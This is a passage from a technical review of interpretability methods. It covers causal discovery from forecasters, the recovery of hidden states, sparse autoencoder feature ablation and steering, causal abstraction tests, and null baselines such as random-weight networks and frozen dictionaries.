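In the most striking early result, adding data from simulated interventions seemed to help the bottleneck more than Lasso in all 12 settings, with p < 10⁻⁵ over 20 seeds. But the data with interventions also contained more time steps. Lade and colleagues added a comparison with equally many time steps and no interventions, and estimate that sample size explained roughly 60% of the advantage. Running more seeds could not have revealed this, because the data with interventions had more time steps in every seed.

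The original interventions overwrote a variable with fresh random noise at every step. As part of the fourth control, Lade and colleagues instead held the variable at a constant, the standard do(X = c) intervention. The advantage over Lasso was then significant in only 3 of 12 settings and averaged 0.002.

Random forcing is arguably a legitimate intervention too, since it resembles a randomised experiment and may reveal more about a variable's effects than holding the variable constant does. The last control addresses this objection by applying the same forcing to other methods. At equal sample size, the forcing raised the bottleneck's AUROC by 0.026 to 0.054. It raised that of classical Granger tests by 0.040 with 20 series and 0.095 with 30, so the benefit had little to do with the bottleneck. Lasso got worse because it fits a separate equation for each series, and the equation for a forced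 series has to fit pure noise. The early comparison with Lasso had therefore measured how well the methods tolerate corrupted data.

The bottleneck kept some advantages over regression. With 20 series, 300 time steps and mildly nonlinear links, it beat the best tuned regression by 0.121 on average. Both methods failed with strongly nonlinear links, and Lasso was better with linear ones. Lade and colleagues tested this at only one combination of series and time steps, so they claim the advantage only for that configuration. The bottleneck also gained about 0.07 more than Lasso from additional ordinary data when there were 20 or 30 series.

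### Other ways to question a forecaster

These failures count against S, and a forecaster may contain information about links that S misses. In a deep network, multiplying the first and last weights ignores everything between them. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, measure how sensitive the prediction is to each past value. They prove that series j at lag ℓ directly causes series i exactly when

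E[(∂ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ₗ)²] > 0.

The method works with any model that fits the probabilities correctly. In simulations, links read from a transformer in roughly this way were on average at least as accurate as those from standard causal-discovery methods.

The theorem's four main assumptions are that hidden variables do not create false dependences, causes take at least one time step to act, the window is long enough to include those causes, and effects do not cancel exactly. *Mask2Cause* (2026) makes similar assumptions for another forecaster and also assumes that the process does not change over time. The unrecorded pressure that moves the barometer violates the assumption about hidden variables, and a better readout cannot fix that.

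The audit doesn't contradict this theorem, which doesn't involve S. But for a linear bottleneck the sensitivities are the entries of W_out W_in, so measuring them would not have improved the audit's results. The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. *Causal Local States* (2026) explains that with limited data, the best predictors need not be the true causes. If several causes carry nearly the same information, a forecaster may need only one of them.

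In *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) check more directly by blanking out one of a trained network's input series and measuring how much its errors grow. On simulated systems of three series, this method scored 0.88 when the links formed a chain and 1.00 when one series drove the other two or two drove the third. These results are encouraging, but the tests were very small.

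### Recovering a state without its mechanism

Often nobody has recorded the variables that matter, and the hope is that the narrow layer will supply them. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley faced this problem around 1950. They explained the electrical impulses of a squid's nerve fibre with three hidden variables, called the gates n, m and h, which control the currents through the membrane. Each gate x moves towards a value set by the voltage V:

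dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V),

where the time constant τ says how slowly it moves.

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, simulated 2,600 recordings from these equations and trained networks on current and voltage alone. The networks predicted the next 20 milliseconds through a layer of one to six units. The researchers then fitted a map from the units and the voltage to the true gates, and scored it by R², the share of the gates' variance it explained.

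The prediction error fell from 0.632 with one unit to 0.455 with three, and the differences between seeds almost disappeared at three. It is tempting to conclude that the network had found the three gates. On new recordings of familiar kinds, three units did give an R² of 0.995. But in one matched comparison a single unit already gave 0.937, because the gates are correlated with each other and with the voltage. Recordings with unfamiliar patterns of stimulation were a harder test:

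| Units | Prediction error | Gates, unfamiliar stimulation (R²) | Value of m (R²) | Speed of m (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.378 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.806 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.395 | 0.841 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

Widening the bottleneck kept improving recovery of the gates up to five or six units, although in most of the wider models at least 95% of the variation stayed within three directions. The number of units at which prediction stops improving sharply is therefore a poor guide to how many are needed for a reading that generalizes.

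The last two columns come from experiments in which the voltage is set from outside. The fitted map gave the value of m almost perfectly, but the voltage alone gave an R² of 0.976. Zang and colleagues also used the map to convert the network's dynamics into a speed for each gate, and the speed for m was mostly wrong.

Part of the reason is that an error e in a gate's value contributes −e/τ to the error in its speed. If τ is 0.1 milliseconds, as it can be for m, an error of 0.01 in the value produces an error of 0.1 per millisecond in the speed. For a gate with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, the same error produces only 0.002. The test therefore penalizes errors in fast gates more heavily. Zang and colleagues also removed this effect by starting the true equations from the network's own estimate of m and comparing the next steps, but the R² for the change in m was still only 0.140 with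 three units.

A model can also recover the state and then respond wrongly to an intervention. Zang and colleagues trained a method that learns explicit equations, with and without the experimenter's command as an input. The two versions recovered the gates about equally well under unfamiliar stimulation, scoring 0.735 and 0.740. When the experimenter set the voltage, the R² for the speed of the learned state was 0.628 with the command and −0.124 without it.

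### A pendulum in curved coordinates

In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated videos of a swinging rod, whose state has two variables, the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. The network compresses two neighbouring frames into a few units and learns to make this summary informative about the summary of the next pair, without reconstructing the images. The information stopped increasing at two units and two frames. Two units match the number of state variables, and two frames are needed because a single frame shows the angle but not the velocity.

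Neither unit was the angle or the velocity, however. The two units formed a plane in which the angle appeared as a direction around the centre and the velocity as the distance from it. Apart from rotation and smooth distortion, they held

(ω + c) cos θ and (ω + c) sin θ,

where c is a constant. When θ is 0, only the first quantity changes with the velocity, and when θ is 90 degrees, only the second does. Someone who tried to name the first unit would get a different answer at each angle.

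This is recovery up to an invertible map, the weakest grade of identifiability, so the objective does not favor separate units for θ and ω. Still, the plane correctly separated swinging from full rotation and contained both equilibrium points. Simple probes (small models trained on labelled examples) could decode both variables.

Martini and colleagues selected the best of ten seeds by the information measured on test videos, so the results show what the method can achieve rather than how it typically performs. Errors grew substantially when they ran the learned dynamics forward. They don't claim that the network learned the right periods or conserved quantities, and they warn that a static feature of a video can be highly predictive without being part of the motion.

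### When compression does favour causes

There are better arguments for compression than the one for S, and they count something other than units. Wieczorek and Roth (2016), in *Causal Compression*, select time points from one series X according to how much they tell about the future of another series Y. Their measure is directed information,

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁…Xᵢ₋₁ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁),

which adds up what the past of X tells about each value of Y beyond the past of Y itself. For two sets A and B of time points in X, they show that

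I(A, B → Y) = I(A → Y) exactly when I(B → Y | A) = 0.

If dropping B loses no directed information, B contributes nothing beyond A. Wieczorek and Roth conclude that the smallest selection keeping all the directed information leaves out only points that make no direct causal contribution.

This requires a causal graph that includes all relevant variables, a known time order and a way to compute directed information. The algorithm also assumes that the data are Gaussian, at least after rescaling each variable. Interpreting the result causally further requires that no variable is an exact copy of another. For example, if the candidates include air pressure and a perfect barometer, dropping the pressure and keeping the barometer loses no directed information.

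The failures of S don't contradict this result. The prediction bottleneck mixed all the series into a few units, while Wieczorek and Roth keep or drop the original time points. They do this with an L1 constraint like that of Lasso, the method that beat the bottleneck. Their evidence is thin, though. On simulated data, they correctly recovered one small graph from 500 samples.

*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) considers data from many environments and counts the length of the model as well as the length of the data encoded with it. Suppose ten countries differ in how often the pressure is low, but storms follow low pressure with probability 0.9 and high pressure with probability 0.1 everywhere. A model that specifies how often pressure is low, and then the probability of a storm given the pressure, needs ten numbers for the first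 part and two for the second, or 12 in total. A model that starts with storms needs ten storm rates and then two more numbers per country for the probability of low pressure with and without a storm. These vary because the share of storms that come with low pressure depends on how common low pressure is. It is 0.9 where half of all days have low pressure and 0.69 where a fifth do. The second model therefore needs 30 numbers to give the same probabilities as the first.

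The argument assumes that few mechanisms change between environments and that the code needs few bits to reuse a mechanism. Liang and colleagues prove that reuse shortens the model under one such code, as long as few distinct mechanisms are needed. They don't assume that the changed variables are known, but they use a weaker notion of cause, in which the true graph is "ill-defined" and a causal direction is a property of the shortest model.

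With little data, the shortest model can also merge mechanisms that differ. If the pressure is unrecorded, the probability of a storm after a low barometer reading is 0.86 in the first of those two countries and 0.76 in the second. A large dataset would justify storing both numbers, which would show that the link from barometer to storm is not stable, but a small one might justify only a single number, which would make the barometer look like a cause. Liang and colleagues found in one simulation that the selected model used more mechanisms as the sample size grew. With unlimited data, model length no longer gives a reason to prefer one equally accurate model over another.

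The bottleneck was trained only to minimize prediction error, so the audit doesn't refute this argument either. Liang and colleagues point out that two networks that make the same predictions have the same error, even if one stores a shared mechanism once and the other learns it separately for each environment.

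## Intervening on features when the true variables are known

Testing whether a feature is a model variable requires changing the feature and observing the output. The result is much easier to judge when the variables are planted, because the experimenter knows in advance which outputs should change and which should not.

### Ablation and steering step by step

Bal's toy network, described earlier, compresses 32 variables x into 8 activations h = Wx and rebuilds them with the output layer

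x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The SAE sits between these two steps. To ablate the unit that matches variable i, Bal takes inputs on which only that variable is active and encodes h into a sparse code. Bal then sets only that unit to zero, decodes the edited code and passes the result through the network's own output layer. The intended effect is the fall in x̂ᵢ compared with the same run without the edit, and the side effect is the average absolute change in the other outputs. Bal defines specificity as the intended effect divided by the side effect, so a value of 100 means the target output falls by 100 times the average change in the others, while a value of 1 means the edit affects the target no more than the others on average.

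Conversely, Bal tests steering by taking inputs where variable i is absent, setting the unit to a fixed strength, and checking whether x̂ᵢ rises.

The test has to include the output layer because removing an active unit always changes the SAE's reconstruction. A test that measured only the reconstruction would show an effect for every active unit, including those whose directions have no effect on the later layers.

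In a language model there is a further complication. The SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly, so putting the reconstruction in its place changes the output even if nobody has edited a feature. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. Because the decoder is a weighted sum of directions, the edited activation is then

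h̃ = h + (new strength − old strength) × dᵢ,

and without an edit it is exactly h.

An ablation may have zero effect because the later layers ignore the feature or because the unit was already off, so Bal reports how often the unit fires alongside every ablation result. Steering can also show zero effect when the edit has the wrong sign. Bal's matching score ignores the sign of the cosine, so a unit can match a variable while pointing the opposite way, but Bal's first steering code always pushed units in the positive direction. On a test case with an opposite match, this drove the output below zero, the final ReLU set it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly zero. With the right sign, the effect was positive.

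### Swapping values between inputs

Zero is not always a sensible value to test with, as the massive activations described earlier show. An interchange intervention instead uses a value the network computes on another input.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) illustrates this with addition. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and carrying a one if the ones digits add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the network carries a one and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, it carries nothing. Suppose also that some part of the network holds the carry. If one runs the network on 27 + 64 (the base) and, during the run, overwrites that part with its value from 18 + 11 (the source), the answer should become 81.

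The prediction is exact, so the test detects side effects as well as missing effects. An answer of 82 would fail the test because the ones digit should not change. A source that also carries a one should leave the answer at 91.

Causal abstraction turns this into a general standard. Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks from earlier work on causal models. An algorithm A with a variable v is a causal abstraction of a network N with a part u if

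N(base, with u from the source) = A(base, with v from the source)

for every pair of base and source. In practice, researchers report the share of pairs for which this holds, called the interchange intervention accuracy. The standard makes "model variable" precise: u plays the role of v if swapping u always does to the network what swapping v does to the algorithm.

The part u does not have to be a neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm has a variable for whether each pair matches. Geiger and colleagues found no set of neurons that could stand for these variables, but they did find the variables by rotating the axes of a layer. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to adjust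 the rotation until swaps along the new axes have the predicted effects.

An SAE feature is another candidate for u. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) puts SAE features in the same class as the axes that distributed alignment search finds, since both are computed by projecting the activation onto a line. For an SAE with a ReLU, this is true only while the feature is active. We can therefore swap a feature's strength between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

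### Any algorithm can fit any network

If a rotation is allowed, one might also allow curved maps, since networks may store some variables along curves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this goes badly wrong. With no restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under assumptions that most networks roughly meet:

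- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

An unrestricted map can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable and put the result in a separate coordinate, even if the network itself never computes that variable. After a swap, the map only has to return an activation for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, and such an activation always exists.

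Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can learn maps of this kind. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. With a flexible enough map, accuracy reached 100% in language models with random, untrained weights. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them, and the map itself must have learned the task. The accuracy of linear maps rose as the model improved and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. But it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps had also learned part of the task.

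The natural reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing on new inputs also limits which maps succeed. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences.

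*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a philosophical version of the reply. An arbitrary map provides real control over the network, so the paper grants that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But such a map lacks explanatory value, because people want an explanation that predicts what the network will do with inputs they haven't tried. A map can do that only if it follows the way the network encodes things.

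This objection is weaker against SAE features than against learned maps, because SAE training fixes the directions before anyone swaps anything, and the training objective contains neither the algorithm nor the desired outputs. The experimenter can still choose the best of thousands of units, but this allows far less freedom than learning a map from the swaps.

### A linear map can also be fooled

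Even a linear map can pass the test spuriously, as a simplified version of an example in *Parasite Features* shows. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, g and n. The first, g, records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and no later layer uses it. The second, n, determines the verb, which is "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so n is always −1.

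We can also describe the same activation with coordinates u = g + n and v = g, and swap only u. For "the man," u is −2 and v is −1. For "the woman," u is 0 and v is 1. Putting the woman's u into the run for "the man" gives n = u − v = 1, so the network continues with "are." The opposite swap gives n = −3, and the verb is "is." Every swap between a man and a woman therefore supports the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The network doesn't follow this rule. The swap produces these verbs because it turns a difference in g, which the network ignores, into a change in n, which the network uses.

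The paper found features of this kind in real language models using a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions. One supported the gender rule in Pythia-1B. Another appeared to be the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which is more worrying because researchers would expect to find a carry there. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy after removing two random dimensions averaged 99.12% (standard deviation 0.13), so the carry dimensions may have been slightly useful, but accuracy hardly depended on them. The paper notes that language models can compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.

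A simpler check is to look at the runs without a swap. In the example, sentences about women already produce "is," which contradicts the rule. In the paper's repeat analysis for the real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the unedited activations already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs.

The paper speculates that an SAE could likewise combine the two directions in a single feature. This is possible because each unit's encoder can read along one direction while its decoder writes along another. But training would reward a unit that reads gender and writes number only if gender and number were correlated in the data.

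### One line for two variables

Bal compared two top-k SAEs with 128 units each. One was limited to 4 active units and the other to 13, although on average fewer than two of the toy network's 32 variables are active per input. The median specificity of ablation was 168.8 for the SAE limited to 4 and zero for the SAE limited to 13, which is the poorly trained one with 17 silent units mentioned earlier.

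That figure of 17 needs a correction. Bal's abstract describes these as 77% of the features that passed the standard threshold, a cosine of 0.90, but according to the body of the paper only one of the 17 reached it. The others were simply the closest units available. Bal later repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible training procedure:

| Limit on active units | Variables matched at 0.90 or more | Matched units that never fired | Median specificity of ablation |
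|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 | 133.8 |
| 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 | 68.3 |

The rate for the poorer SAE is therefore closer to one in six than to three in four. Even that rate is uncertain, because the repeat produced a much better SAE from supposedly the same settings. In the original experiments, SAEs with a limit of 13 had matched only about 11% of the variables at this threshold. Bal attributes the changed counts to training that ended in different weights.

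The five silent units in the repeat are more informative than the rates, because they all have the same explanation. When a network has to store two rarely active variables in one dimension, it tends to place them in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair. In Bal's toy network, variables 1 and 8 form such a pair, with a cosine of −0.9998.

Let d be the direction of variable 1. When only variable 1 is on, at strength 1, the activation is d. When only variable 8 is on, the activation is almost exactly −d. One SAE unit projects the activation onto d and applies a ReLU, so ignoring offsets, its strength is ReLU(1) = 1 in the first case and ReLU(−1) = 0 in the second. The unit always fires for variable 1, and ablating it has a specificity of 535. It never fires for variable 8, so ablating it has no effect on that variable. The unit still matches both variables under a score that ignores the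 sign of the cosine, with a score of 0.9997 for variable 8.

Steering, by contrast, can raise either of two variables. Forcing the unit to a positive strength adds d to the activation and raises variable 1 in the output. Forcing it to a negative strength adds −d, which raises variable 8 with a specificity of 310. Someone could therefore use this unit to produce variable 8 but not to monitor it.

Because the encoder can never produce a negative strength, steering with one shows that the network uses the direction but not that the SAE's unit represents variable 8. The unit along d is also probably not the only unit involved. A non-negative unit that points along d cannot rebuild −d, so either the SAE loses variable 8 whenever it occurs, or other units rebuild it. With 128 units for 22 variables, the SAE has ample room for a second unit that points along −d and fires for variable 8. Bal's procedure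 tests only the closest unit by unsigned cosine, so it would overlook the second unit if the first were even slightly closer. In that case, the fault would lie in the matching rule and not in the SAE. Requiring a positive cosine would settle which of the two is at fault.

Bal also ran the test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 small has no planted variables, so for each of 83 concepts Bal wrote eight sentences about it and eight without it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only 7 concepts had a unit with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the concept's direction, and one of those 7 units never fired when its concept was present. With so few cases, a 95% interval for the true rate of such units runs from under 1% to about 58%. The directions themselves may be a larger problem, since a single unit was the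 closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Grammar features that control nothing

Toy networks like Bal's only copy their input to their output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) built known variables into a task where the network has to compute with them. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to generate strings from three artificial grammars. Dyck-2 contains correctly nested brackets of two types, Expr contains arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, and English contains simple sentences with a subject, a verb and sometimes an object. More than 99% of the strings the transformers generated were valid.

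Writing a valid Expr string requires keeping count of the expressions still needed to complete it. The count starts at 1, and a symbol that takes m arguments changes it by m − 1. If the first symbol is an operator with two arguments, the count rises to 2, and a digit then lowers it to 1. Menon and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active when the count was 1 (correlation 0.972). In the English grammar, they found features for adjectives (0.985), adverbs (0.999) and other parts of speech.

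They then clamped one feature, holding it at a fixed strength while the transformer generated text. They tried its highest observed strength, zero and the negative of that highest strength. If the Expr feature controlled when to stop, clamping it high should have made the transformer finish after one more expression. In the examples they list, the unfinished strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the transformer produced exactly those numbers under every clamp. In English, only nouns can follow adjectives, so clamping the adjective feature should have changed how often nouns appeared. Clamping it at eleven strengths had essentially no visible effect on the mix of words or on the grammar.

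Menon and colleagues examined only SAEs that left the transformer able to generate mostly valid strings, so bad reconstructions do not explain this result. The transformer probably does have a counter, since it could hardly produce valid strings without one. It may store the counter in several features, so that fixing the value of one leaves the others to determine the output, or later layers may read the counter from a direction that the feature only partly captures. In either case, the feature was not a model variable, even though it had a correlation of 0.97 with a variable that the network needs.

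Menon and colleagues suggest that SAE training should reward causal effects directly. Let l₁ be the code for one word, l₂ the most similar code in the same string, and g the rest of the computation from the code to the output. For a random λ between 0 and 1, they add the penalty

‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖².

If λ is ½, the penalty requires a code halfway between two words to produce an output halfway between their outputs. After training with it, clamping the adjective feature did shift the frequency of nouns in the expected direction. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix of words shifted noticeably.

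The method worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and Menon and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The penalty is zero when g is linear, so it favours features whose effects are roughly proportional to their strength. In this grammar, an adjective, verb or adverb determines by itself what may come next. What may follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, and the transformer has to look back at earlier words to find out, which is strongly nonlinear. The counters in Expr and the nesting in Dyck-2 also require looking back, and the method found no causal features for them.

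The penalty would also be zero if the code had no effect on the output. It favors simple effects but does not require the code to have any, so the method relies on the reconstruction error to keep the code informative. Menon and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Steering one concept moves others

The networks in these experiments were trained on artificial data. Mueller and colleagues kept the planted variables but used two ordinary pretrained language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 383,000 English sentences with known values of four concepts:

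- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For instance, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. They could also control how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together in the SAE training data.

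The features did well on correlational measures. Most carried information about only one concept, and simple classifiers could predict every concept from the codes. But each concept was spread over many features. Classifiers limited to a small number of features kept improving as the limit rose to about ten, which is a lot for a concept as simple as tense. For SAEs trained with a plain L1 penalty, they kept improving beyond that.

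A feature that carries a single concept should affect only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues selected one feature for each concept value and set it to five times its highest strength in the training data. They chose each feature based on its estimated effect on the output, because earlier work had found that features that detect a concept in the input often don't control it in the output. They then used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how the probability of every concept value changed.

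They summarise the results with two ratios. The numerator of both is the change in a concept value when one steers its own feature. For **selectivity**, the denominator is the sum of the changes that the same feature causes in the values of the other three concepts. For **independence**, it is the sum of the changes that the features of the other three concepts cause in this value. All changes are absolute changes in log probability, and a perfectly clean feature would have an infinite score. The averages were low:

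| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| L1 penalty | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

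(A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences. Mueller and colleagues trained it on the last layer and the others on a middle layer, so its scores are not strictly comparable.)

A selectivity of 0.30 means that the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each moves on average a little less than half as much as the target. The score is somewhat harsh, because a push towards the past tense also lowers "present," and that counts as a side effect. Some features did much better than average, and the most selective one scored 2.74 in Pythia and 1.21 in Gemma, so steering a single concept fairly cleanly is possible but unusual.

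Correlated training data does not explain the side effects, since raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 left most scores about the same or improved them. Insufficient sparsity isn't a good explanation either. On a typical input, 40 to 50% of the units were active in the SAEs with an L1 penalty and only a few percent were active in the top-k SAEs, but the two types scored about the same.

The side effects were predictable. If steering one feature changes the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.4 and steering another changes them by 0.3, steering both should change them by 0.7, provided the two edits don't interact. Adding the individual effects in this way predicted the results of double edits with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features act on separate subspaces of the activations, but that each can still affect several concepts in the output.

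They think the features are more likely to blame than the classifiers, since each classifier recognised its own concept and performed at chance on the others. This explanation leaves out the language model, whose later layers learned from ordinary text. Scientific writing in that text may well be more neutral in tone than fantasy, so even a perfect "science" feature could shift the sentiment of the output, and this side effect would accurately reflect the model. Steering at five times the highest observed strength also gives the later layers activations that they rarely or never receive otherwise. Repeating the test with directions from the supervised classifiers, at ordinary strengths, would help to distinguish flaws in the features from the model's normal behaviour.

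## Testing features of trained networks, where the variables are unknown

Nobody knows the true variables of a trained language model, so researchers judge its features by indirect scores. They measure how well a description predicts when a feature fires, how well the feature predicts a concept, and how much editing the feature changes the output. A method that has found nothing can still score well on these measures, so researchers need a null comparison, which is the score the same method gets when the structure in question is absent.

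### What a score has to beat

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting neural networks often produce similar false positives.

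The more features a dictionary has, the more likely it is that one of them matches a concept by chance. Suppose a concept shifts a model's activations by a distance of 10 along one direction in 2,304 dimensions, and that activations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the concept's direction, but the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. The concept therefore shifts activations by about 0.9 along this best random direction, and a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies about 67% of inputs correctly. Testing on new inputs wouldn't show that the match arose by chance, because the direction does carry some information about the concept.

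For a formal test, one runs the method on the real case and on B null cases, then computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null cases, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The right null depends on the claim:

| Null comparison | What it keeps | What a better score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, with edits of equal size | The size of the disturbance | The direction matters |
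| Random subsets of features, equally many and equally active | The dictionary and the amount removed | The selected features matter more than others |
| A dictionary frozen at random values | The network, the data and the rest of the training | Learning the frozen part helped |
| A network with random weights | The architecture and the input text | The network's training produced the structure |

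### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to BERT, an early language model from Google. Linear classifiers sorted film reviews into positive and negative using the activations of one layer. For every layer of the trained model, they did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 copies with random weights. In a similar test with parts of speech, only classifiers using the middle layers did better than those using the random copies.

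The trained layers do contain this information. But the words of a review already reveal a lot about its sentiment, and random layers pass much of that on, so BERT's training accounts only for the improvement over the random copies.

A third test tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. The null model kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The final layers of the trained model explained clearly more than that, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings.

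SAEs can produce the same kind of false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights. If a random layer preserves information about which word is present, an SAE unit can fire on that word, and a person can describe the unit correctly. Such a feature could be a semantic variable, but the network never learned to use it. A good description therefore can't rule out that the features of trained models are equally shallow, though the random-weight result doesn't show that they are.

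### Frozen random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model's trained weights and restricted the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but after each training step the procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine with its starting value has fallen below 0.8.
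- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so each unit responds to a random projection of the activation. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 units, and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 units.

For the interpretability score, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described a unit from texts that strongly activated it. Another copy used the description to guess which of 100 texts activated the unit, half of which did. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier given only the unit most closely related to a concept, such as sentiment. Guessing at random gives 0.5 on both scores. In the causal editing test, the researchers transferred unit values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model would give Japan as the country Paris is in but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score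 averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Causal editing |
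|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | not stated | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | not stated | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The abstract doesn't name a baseline for the 0.87, but the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder in the table also had some advantage because its random directions were drawn with the same covariance as real activations.

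"Match" overstates these results. Across both models and all layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds per SAE. It was better on explained variance in all 30. Still, the gaps are uncomfortably small for scores meant to show that an SAE has learned the model's variables.

The editing score should be compared with that of an edit that does nothing. Such an edit leaves the target fact unchanged but preserves all the others, so it scores about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to no effect, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 is a success. On the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there are uninformative.

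The test also uses a trained mask to choose which units to transfer. When Hoang and colleagues applied the same kind of mask to other SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 units for a city's country, more than the layer's 2,304 dimensions. Between 1,167 and 7,715 of these units were active in at least eight contexts. With that many directions to choose from, an edit can succeed even if no single unit represents the country.

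### Whether the soft-frozen decoder still learns

A cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so one can object that the soft-frozen decoder is not random. Korznikov and colleagues reply that a 37-degree turn covers very little of a 2,304-dimensional space. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true direction lying that close to any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

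That calculation shows that a unit can't line up closely with such a direction, but a unit can be useful without doing so. Let r be a unit's starting direction and f a true direction. In so many dimensions, the two are almost perpendicular. The unit can therefore move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f,

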